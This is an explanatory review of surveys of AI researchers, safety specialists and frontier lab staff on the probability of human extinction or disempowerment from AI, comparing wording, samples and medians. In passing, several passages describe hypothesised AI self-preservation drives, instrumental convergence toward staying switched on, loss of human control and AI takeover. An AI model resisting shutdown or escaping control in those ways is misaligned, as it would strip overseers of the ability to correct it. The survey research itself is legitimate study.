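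These answers reflect respondents' views when they were surveyed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that its panel of scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026.

AI researchers' median estimates of extinction risk did not change between 2022 and 2023, even though the date by which they gave machines even odds of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

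### What the questions asked

Since 2016, the survey has asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls "high-level machine intelligence". Respondents then divide 100 percent probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst category was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2 percent in 2019 with a similar question, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*.

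Grace came to think that "extremely bad" was ambiguous, so she added two questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" in 2022 and a third in 2023. Each respondent saw only one of these questions, chosen at random.

| Cause named in the question | 2022: median, mean (people) | 2023: median, mean (people) |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5%, 15.7% (149) | 5%, 16.2% (1,321) |
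| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10%, 20.5% (162) | 10%, 19.4% (661) |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | 5%, 14.4% (655) |

The estimates for loss of control (second row) are too high to be consistent with those for extinction caused by AI advances (first row). Extinction from loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the first probability has to be at least as high as the second, but it was lower in both years.

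Grace suggested in 2022 that this might just be because different people answered the two questions. Chance could explain the gap between the means that year, since each group had only about 150 people. It is a poor explanation for 2023, when many more people answered and the medians were again 5 and 10 percent. If the wording made no difference, a gap in means as large as the one in 2023 would occur less than one time in a hundred.

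A more likely reason is that naming a cause helps people picture the outcome. Respondents who read only about "AI advances" have to think of a route to extinction themselves, and some will not think of a convincing one. The doubling of the median also overstates the effect. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10.

The format of the answer also matters. In 2023, respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean of 9 percent on the general question, which had them divide 100 percent among outcomes, but the mean was 16.2 percent when they estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment separately. If anything, the first figure should be higher, because extremely bad outcomes ought to include both extinction and disempowerment, and the general question also assumes that very capable machines will exist. Perhaps dividing up 100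 percent reminds people of the good outcomes they also expect.

Wording affected predictions about timing much more than it affected median estimates of extinction risk. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, but when Grace and colleagues asked about automating every *occupation*, the date was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites this 69-year gap as evidence that framing can substantially change experts' answers.

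The estimates might be less stable if respondents did not answer in percentages. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million. The lower estimates came from people who first read about other unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that a researcher who thought the risk was tiny and wanted to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. That is a reasonable way to read the existing answers, but it does not show what AI researchers would say after reading the same examples.

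### Why the mean is three times the median

The 2023 median of 5 percent and mean of 16.2 percent come from the same 1,321 people. A few high answers can produce a gap like this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent. The median is 5 percent and the mean is 16.3 percent, with about half of the mean coming from the answer of 80. If that answer were 20 instead, the mean would fall to 10.3 percent and the median would not change.

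On the general question in 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while 48 percent put it at 10 percent or more. In 2023, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more, depending on which of the three questions they saw.

Whether the median or the mean is better depends on its use. The median is the middle researcher's answer and is hardly affected by a few extreme answers. The mean reflects how worried the concerned researchers are, which makes sense if each answer is evidence about the risk, but a few answers of 80 or 90 percent can raise it considerably. Neither measures how much researchers disagree.

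In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

### Support for safety research

The surveys also asked whether society should give AI safety research a higher priority. In 2016, 47 percent of respondents said it should, compared with 68 percent of Zhang and colleagues' respondents in 2019. Some of the increase may be due to Zhang and colleagues' different definition of safety research. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 survey reworded or altered many of the questions.

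The 2023 survey removes part of this doubt, because Grace and colleagues gave some respondents the earlier definition, which describes safety research as work that mainly aims to minimize the risks of AI systems rather than improve their capabilities. Other respondents saw the same text with one more example, research on reducing bias. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, and overall 70 percent wanted a higher priority for safety research. Support has therefore risen well above its 2016 level, though it remains unclear how much of the rise had happened by 2019.

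The definition's examples included research on long-term existential risks, but also work to make algorithms easier to interpret and policy research on how the public can benefit from AI. A researcher who considers talk of extinction absurd could easily want more of the last two, so these figures don't measure fear of extinction.

Respondents who wanted more safety research did not necessarily want slower AI progress. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one.

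Respondents also read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

### Why experts disagree

Probability estimates don't explain why researchers disagree. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked about the beliefs behind the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 (10 percent) took part. Of the participants, two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry, and 9 percent were safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

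Respondents rated nine statements. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is consistent because a risk can warrant concern and still be overstated.

The answers tended to reflect one of two outlooks. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off any that misbehave, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that people may not be able to control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

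Much of the disagreement thus concerns what future systems will be like. About half of respondents (51 percent) expected self-preservation and control drives to emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, and 35 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Agreement with the statement about turning AI off was related to when respondents thought developers should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. On a five-point scale, agreement averaged 3.4 among people who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among people who never wanted it.

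Respondents who saw AI as a tool also knew less about safety research. Field asked how familiar respondents were with *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. The paper's abstract says that only 21 percent "had heard of" the concept, but this can't be right, because the other 37 percent said they knew at least a little about it. The 21 percent appears to be the share who knew it fairly well or better.

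Many were also unfamiliar with other safety concepts. Fifty-eight percent knew at most the name of *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to supervise AI on work that people can't easily check themselves, and 33 percent knew at most the name of the alignment problem.

However, specialist terms are often unfamiliar to people outside the specialty. Field assigned instrumental convergence the same difficulty level as empirical risk minimization, a standard concept in machine learning theory, and 43 percent of respondents had either never heard of empirical risk minimization or knew only its name.

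Field concludes that communication about AI safety should start with the basic concepts. That would change minds only if learning the concepts makes people more concerned, but concern could instead lead people to learn the concepts. People who worry about the danger may become safety researchers, and those who find it implausible have little reason to read about it. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so a sceptic could equally attribute the disagreement to gaps in their knowledge.

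### What researchers worry about most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words instead of asking for probabilities. In June and July 2024 the team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, a site where researchers share work before publication. This group is broader than the one AI Impacts surveys because it includes scientists in other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it.

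O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, using up to three per answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent). Existential risk appeared in 3.4 percent of answers (about 126). They concluded that the prominence of existential risk in the media and in policy does not reflect researchers' priorities.

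The 3 percent depends partly on how the team defined its categories. Another 4 percent of answers were about aligning or controlling AI, 2 percent about superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6 percent about unspecified safety fears and 1 percent about humans losing agency or meaning. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12 percent of answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it involved subjective judgment and that more people worried about control or alignment than about existential risk as such. Even the combined group is only about half the size of the group concerned with how people use AI, which accounts for nearly 25 percent of answers.

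These results are compatible with the AI Impacts median of 5 percent because the UCL question allows each person one main worry, while AI Impacts asks everyone about the same outcome, whether or not it worries them most. A researcher who thinks AI is certain to flood the internet with fake news and has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity may well name fake news as her main worry. The UCL team would then count her among the 97 percent who did not name existential risk, though her estimate would match the AI Impacts median.

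The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows signs of the same pattern. Eighty-six percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of eleven scenarios. Fifty-five percent said people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, also found that the risks experts worry about most are not always the ones rated most severe. Of 24 risks, the risk of overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when the experts chose their top three concerns, but twentieth in severity. Part of the difference may be because experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise but chose their top concerns from the full list.

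Open questions can also miss concerns that people would express if somebody raised the subject. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. None of the UCL team's categories covers this risk. The interviews took place a year later, with a much more select group, but their focus on automated AI research must also have brought this risk to mind.

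The two surveys are a little hard to reconcile. If the 5 percent referred only to extinction, it would mean about 400 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. Anyone who ranked dangers by expected deaths would put that far above misinformation, so most researchers evidently choose their main worry some other way. They may think extinction is remote or that they can do little about it. They may also not take their own estimates very seriously, which is one of the main criticisms of the AI Impacts surveys.

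### Criticism of the AI Impacts surveys

Several researchers objected to the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was invited to take part but did not respond. She suspected that other busy people did the same, which would skew the sample toward junior researchers and people eager to give their views. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the leading AI ethics conferences.

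Self-selection can make a large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard University almost the same extinction question that researchers answered in 2023. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers. The attendees were not AI researchers in general, and they answered more than two years later, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend.

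AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that its own sample is not skewed like this. The 2023 invitation described the survey's topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95 percent of people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions on extinction. Most persuasively, the median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents had hardly any reason to join a survey to raise the alarm.

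This makes it unlikely that committed activists are responsible for the median. It doesn't rule out other kinds of bias, because 85 percent of the people contacted never answered. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey to give their reasons. Twelve did, and two of them wanted to avoid the consequences they expected from such research, such as more attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems. Some known differences in who responded would instead lower the median. For example, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to respond, but those who did gave higher median estimates of extinction risk.

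AI Impacts and the UCL team also disagree about the UCL survey's response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6 percent, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. AI Impacts puts it at 4 percent, which counts only the 4,260 whose answers the team analyzed. AI Impacts' own survey had a higher response rate, 15 percent counting everyone who answered any question and 14 percent counting only those who reached the end.

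Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. The general question about good and bad outcomes does require that assumption, but the three questions about extinction and disempowerment do not, and their medians were the same or higher.

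Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The version that mentions loss of control gives a vague cause, and it produced higher estimates. More detail would therefore not necessarily make respondents less worried, although a specific scenario might seem less plausible to them than a general phrase.

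Dietterich also doubted that most respondents perform "a careful risk analysis". Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5 percent, which counters the self-selection objection but supports his doubt, since these people had almost no considered opinion. Researchers who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates, so more thought does not seem to make the worry disappear. But they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

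AI Impacts accepts that experts' predictions are often inconsistent and should not be treated as reliable forecasts. Grace defends the survey on the more modest grounds that it disproves the common, reassuring claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. That conclusion doesn't require the 5 percent figure to be accurate, only that many researchers sincerely consider the risk real.

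Some critics are suspicious of AI Impacts' sponsors. The group has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on existential risk from AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said that some people in AI were uncomfortable with letting the movement set the agenda. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think. AI Impacts adds that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce bias.

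Anyone can read the survey questions, so a sponsor would find it hard to distort the results secretly. A sponsor's interests could more easily influence which subjects a survey covers. AI Impacts asked thousands of people about extinction, which produced a number newspapers could put in a headline. The UCL team, which wanted to challenge the focus on extreme risks, chose a question that recorded existential risk only when it was a respondent's greatest worry.

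News reports also overstated the survey's findings. Respondents estimated the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, but according to Scientific American, news reports announced that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Some respondents' written comments mentioned disasters that people would survive. AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction, and that the share may be low.

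## Risk estimates from alignment researchers and frontier lab staff

People who specialise in AI risk put the danger well above 5 percent, the typical answer among machine learning researchers in general. In three surveys of specialists between 2020 and 2026, median estimates for the broadest questions ranged from 10 to 30 percent. The specialists include alignment researchers and people who study policy, strategy or forecasting.

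### Bensinger's 2021 survey

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He wrote directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts passed the survey on to colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university centres, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Forty-four people answered (about 38 percent). The number of people surveyed is approximate partly because the contact at OpenAI posted the survey in an 85-person chat channel and guessed how many members were eligible.

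Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". In the first, the cause was too little technical AI safety research, and in the second, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20 percent for the first question and 30 percent for the second, and the means were about 30 and 40 percent. One respondent answered about 2 percent to both, and another answered more than 95 percent to both.

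Both questions asked about the future falling far short of its potential, which could happen without extinction, even if humanity survived in comfort. One respondent pointed out that the wording covered both the destruction of the world and a wonderful future that falls short of a better one, and gave a number between their estimates for the two. Another answered 50 percent to the second question but said a narrower reading would lower it to about 15. Bensinger had left the threshold vague on purpose, because in many of the scenarios that worried people nearly everything of value would be lost. He later said he might include a numerical threshold if he ran the survey again.

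Answers to the second question varied by employer. MIRI staff gave a mean of 80 percent and a median of 70, while OpenAI staff gave a mean of 21 and a median of 26. The median was still 26 percent among respondents who named another employer, so MIRI staff do not account for the whole result. These groups are tiny. Only five of the 44 respondents said they worked at MIRI, none named DeepMind, and 17 did not name an employer.

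Bensinger, who worked among safety researchers, also compared the results with a prediction he had made in 2017. He had estimated that at least 80 percent of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would see a greater than 10 percent chance of a drastic loss caused by unsolved safety problems. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from these organisations (58 percent) gave more than 10 percent on the first question. Bensinger thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that the result cast some doubt on his original claim.

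### The Carlier, Clarke and Schuett survey

In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations. Seventy-five replied, a response rate of 56 percent, compared with 15 percent for Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers. The sample still doesn't represent AI experts in general because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* pointed out, the survey went only to people who were already concerned about AI.

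*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* was designed mainly to find out how specialists expect a catastrophe to happen. Respondents assumed that a catastrophe occurs and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. If a researcher thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and assigns a fifth of it to one scenario, their estimate for that scenario is 2 percent, not 20 percent.

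Carlier and colleagues also asked how likely an existential catastrophe due to AI was. With no deadline, the median estimate was 10 percent and the mean was 23 percent. For the next 50 years, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 12 percent. Their definition included both extinction and a future in which humanity survives but falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. AI needed only to be a significant factor in the outcome.

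The median was a third of that for Bensinger's second question, although this definition should have produced higher estimates because it included people misusing AI as well as AI systems going wrong. Both surveys went to MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy. MIRI staff made up a smaller share of Carlier and colleagues' respondents (only one of the 43 who named an employer worked there), but that can't fully explain the gap, since Bensinger's other respondents also gave high estimates.

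The answer format may have mattered too. Carlier and colleagues had people choose from a list that started at 0.0001 percent and offered 14 options below 10 percent but only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger's respondents could write any number, but some knew that he considered the risk high, and he acknowledged that this might have influenced them. With samples this small, chance could also explain part of the gap.

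### The 2026 summit survey

A newer survey comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field. In February, before the event, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. The middle half of the answers were between 14 and 50 percent, nobody answered below 5, and nine people answered 70 or more.

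The question did not mention AI, and one respondent wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. The survey therefore does not show that AI safety leaders see a 25 percent chance of AI killing everyone.

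Respondents typically gave a 50 percent chance that, by 2033, AI would be able to do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who expected this sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (-0.25), with timing accounting for only about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about something else, such as whether people will be able to control these systems.

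Forty-three of the 59 attendees wanted the field to spend more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the attendees slightly favored spending less effort on the danger of AI itself taking over. This doesn't mean they considered an AI takeover unlikely, since they may have thought the danger already got enough attention.

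A critic objected that the survey's organisers had invited attendees partly because they shared an outlook, recommended memos to them by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. One of the organisers accepted that the guest list leaned in one direction but thought the memos had less influence. Attendees had voted on which memos to feature, and many had probably answered the survey before reading them. Still, the 59 responses are not independent, because the respondents read the same work and talk to one another.

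### Staff estimates from Conjecture and the frontier labs

Nobody appears to have published a systematic poll of frontier lab staff on catastrophic risk in 2025 or 2026. The older evidence comes from a few OpenAI employees in Bensinger's survey, one small company's internal survey, and informal questions to lab researchers.

Conjecture (2023), a London AI safety start-up that is not a frontier lab, ran the internal survey in April 2023 with 23 employees from across the company. They gave a median of 70 percent and a mean of 59 percent for the chance that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. When the question also covered deliberate misuse, the median was 80 percent and the mean 71 percent. No respondent gave an answer below 10 percent to either question.

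The question about loss of control is worded much like the one AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers, whose median answer was 10 percent in both 2022 and 2023. The median at Conjecture was seven times as high, a gap that the wording can't explain. Unlike among researchers at large, a minority of lower answers at Conjecture pulled the mean below the median.

Conjecture's staff answered both questions and, unlike the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, gave a higher average for the broader one, as they should. Respondents' main complaint was that neither question had a deadline, although the employee who ran the survey suspected that most people had this century in mind.

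Gladstone AI, a consultancy, wrote a report on AI risks for the US State Department. ABC17 News reported in 2024 that Gladstone had privately asked experts at frontier labs how likely they thought it was that an AI incident could have "global and irreversible effects" that year. The answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. According to The Business Standard's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans*, Gladstone called the estimates informal and warned that they were open to bias.

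Those are high estimates for a single year. At a constant 4 percent a year, the chance of such an event within a decade would be 34 percent, and at 20 percent a year it would be 89 percent. The lab experts may have been thinking of something much milder than extinction. One of them told Gladstone that a future model could "break democracy" if people used it to manipulate voters. Gladstone has also described the question differently, as the chance that the world would "end up on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" during 2024. Under that wording, the catastrophe itself could come much later, so its absence in 2024 does not refute the estimates. Gladstone says it polled only a "handful" of people, so the range does not show what a typical employee believed.

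### What Coxon and Hubinger said

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it "could kill us all by the ...". He also said that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

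Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the risk at over 10 percent in the next ten years. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and was not clearly on track to find one. Gulf Daily News reported that he called the risk from existing models "low". He worried about future systems that improve themselves, and did not explain how they might kill everyone.

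These statements agree less closely than the word "correct" suggests. Coxon said what AI "could" do by about 2030 but gave no probability, so colleagues who put the risk at 1 percent and at 50 percent could both agree with him. Hubinger gave a number, but for a period that runs to 2036. If he expects most of the danger to come late in that period, his estimate for 2030 could be far below 10 percent.

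It is also unclear how many people Coxon was speaking for. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported his claim more cautiously, as a belief held by "some" who work on AI. Coxon distinguished between his two employers, saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but were caught in a race (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). If he is right about OpenAI, many people who build AI do not feel the fear he described.

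Other colleagues supported Coxon. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. Marks added that many staff "desperately want to slow down", but that the companies continue because of commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise get ahead. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Joe Benton, also a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported that researchers at OpenAI also backed the warning.

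No named colleague at either company seems to have contradicted Coxon in public, but that is weak evidence that they agree with him. An engineer who thinks the risk is negligible may not bother to argue with a post that more than 100 million people have viewed, and both companies were preparing to go public, which gave staff another reason to stay quiet. The three Anthropic employees who supported Coxon all work on safety, so their support doesn't show what the company's other engineers or its sales staff believe. Coxon wasn't on a safety team, but he felt strongly enough to resign, so he may not be typical either. All four may be describing their colleagues honestly and still overestimate how many agree with them, as Bensinger apparently did in 2017.

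Some outside critics of the labs suspect that talk of extinction is a sales tactic. They argue that it makes the products seem powerful, raises the companies' valuations and invites regulation that would protect the companies from competitors. Coxon had little to gain from Anthropic in this way. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he said that he had joined four months earlier and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, although he still owned equity in OpenAI. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence would also be unlikely to attract investors.

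Coxon acknowledged that he was not revealing any secrets about what industry leaders believe, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". The post's enormous audience doesn't make the claim more credible, because, as Lichtenberg pointed out, a belief can spread through repetition whether or not it is true.

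Coxon's remark about private fears is harder to check. In 2021, Bensinger similarly suspected that specialists might avoid giving high estimates in public for fear of sounding like cranks. The answers to his survey were higher than most estimates specialists had published under their own names. But earlier anonymous surveys, including the one by Carlier and colleagues, had produced lower figures, so anonymity alone does not reliably lead to higher estimates.

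### What each estimate covers

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Cause or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 2020 (Carlier and colleagues) | Existential catastrophe, including survival with most potential lost | None | AI at least a significant factor | Median 10%, mean 23% |
| Specialists, 2021 (Bensinger) | Future drastically less valuable than it could have been | None | AI not doing what its deployers intended | Median 30%, mean 40% |
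| Conjecture staff, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | Human inability to control AI | Median 70%, mean 59% |
| Frontier lab experts, for Gladstone's 2024 report | "Global and irreversible effects" | End of 2024 | An AI incident | 4% to 20% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None given | 25% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | No cause named | Median 25%, mean 34% |
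| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | None given | More than 10% |

The estimates in this table cover different outcomes and periods, so a lower estimate can reflect greater concern. Hubinger's estimate is lower than the summit median, but it covers only extinction within ten years, while the attendees' estimates also included a second outcome and covered more than seventy years. The attendee who put the chance of extinction by 2100 below 10 percent is clearly less worried about it than Hubinger.

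Nolan described Hubinger's figure as close to the 10 percent that machine learning researchers gave in 2022 for loss of control. The percentages are similar, but the researchers' question set no deadline and included outcomes in which people lose control but survive. A researcher could therefore have answered 10 percent while putting the chance of extinction by 2036 at close to zero.

News reports also sometimes change which event an estimate refers to. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, is widely quoted as giving odds of 10 to 20 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives these as the odds of human extinction, while Lichtenberg gives them as the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe, which could be much less severe.

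The table omits some statements because they are conditional. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board the day after Coxon resigned, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. In that case, he added, "most people could die". We can't turn this into an overall probability without knowing how likely he thinks people are to build superintelligence that way.

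Even a figure with a clear event and deadline may not have been calculated. According to Axios, 10 percent can be shorthand inside a lab for great uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. An engineer who says that one flight in ten will crash can count flights and crashes. Most people would understand the 10 percent figure the same way, but Hubinger has nothing comparable to count.

### Why specialists give higher estimates

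Part of the gap between specialists and other researchers exists because people who already think the risk is high are more likely to choose safety work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 AI researchers put the risk at 2 percent and the other 100 put it at 30 percent. The average is 4.8 percent. If one in a hundred of the first group and one in five of the second go into safety research, the safety field will have 9 people at 2 percent and 20 at 30 percent. Its average will be about 21 percent, even though nobody has changed their estimate.

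Risk estimates differed between fields before the present safety community existed. Astral Codex Ten describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 percent, compared with around 7 percent among technical AI researchers. Selection probably also works in the opposite direction. Someone who worries about biased algorithms and thinks human-level AI is far off is more likely to join the AI ethics community, and has little reason to attend a summit on existential security.

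Specialists may be right about the risk even if worry drew them to the subject, and studying a danger full-time may help them see problems that others miss. Field found a link between knowledge of safety research and concern, but this could arise because concerned people seek out the research or because learning about it makes people more concerned. Separating the two explanations would require asking people for their estimates before they start work on AI safety and again several years later, which none of these surveys did.

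Selection can raise or lower risk estimates among frontier lab staff. Some people join because they think the danger is great and hope to reduce it, the reason Marks gives for working at Anthropic. Others who are equally worried refuse to work for a company that builds the technology, or resign as Coxon did. A poll of Anthropic's current staff would miss people who refused or resigned, so a low average could mean either that the company's researchers see little danger or that the most worried have already left.

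## Differences by country, seniority and employer

Few of the surveys had enough respondents to compare groups reliably. Zhang and colleagues had 524 respondents but showed each person only some of the questions, so several of their comparisons between countries have fewer than 20 people on one side. Only large differences in such data are worth considering.

### Country and military work

Zhang and colleagues grouped ML researchers by where they earned their undergraduate degrees, which may differ from their nationality or place of work. Thirty-nine percent of respondents did so in Asia, but only 12 percent worked there, and very few worked in China. Most respondents who studied in China had therefore probably left, and their views may differ from those of researchers who stayed.

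The table shows each group's average support for three kinds of military work, from -2 ("strongly oppose") to +2 ("strongly support"), with the number of people asked in brackets.

| Kind of work | Studied in the US | Studied in China | Studied in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | -1.24 (65) | -0.89 (41) | -1.46 (83) |
| Surveillance | -0.34 (65) | 0.21 (43) | -0.52 (67) |
| Logistics | 0.77 (68) | 0.38 (40) | 0.22 (62) |

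All three groups opposed work on autonomous weapons the most and work on logistics the least. Researchers who had studied in Europe were the least favourable to every kind of work. Those who had studied in China were the least opposed to autonomous weapons and slightly favoured surveillance work, which the other two groups opposed on average. The gaps between the China and Europe groups on weapons and surveillance are hard to explain by chance, although comparing this many groups will produce a few large gaps by chance alone.

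Zhang and colleagues asked about work for the military or intelligence agencies of the country where the respondent did research. Someone who grew up in China but worked in the United States was therefore judging work for the US military, so these figures don't measure Chinese support for the Chinese military.

In a separate question, researchers rated how important it is to prevent AI-assisted surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties, on a scale from 0 to 3. Those who had studied in Europe rated this 2.81, those in the United States 2.50, and those in China 2.10. Because the answers to both questions differ in the same direction, the difference over surveillance is probably the best-supported one between countries on the uses of AI.

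Researchers educated in China rated the importance of reducing risks from US-China competition at 2.26 on average, compared with 1.90 for those educated in the United States and 1.59 for those educated in Europe. This order would make sense if people from the two rival countries care most about the rivalry. However, only 17 China-educated researchers answered, and the gap between them and the US-educated group was not statistically significant. The gap between the China-educated and Europe-educated groups is about twice as large and less likely to be chance. It doesn't seem to reflect a general Asian view, because the other researchers who had studied in Asia averaged about 1.6, the same as the Europe-educated group.

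### Trust in Chinese and Western institutions

The largest differences between countries are in trust in Chinese institutions to shape AI in the public's interest, which Zhang and colleagues asked respondents to rate from 0 to 3. Each rating below comes from 14 to 30 people.

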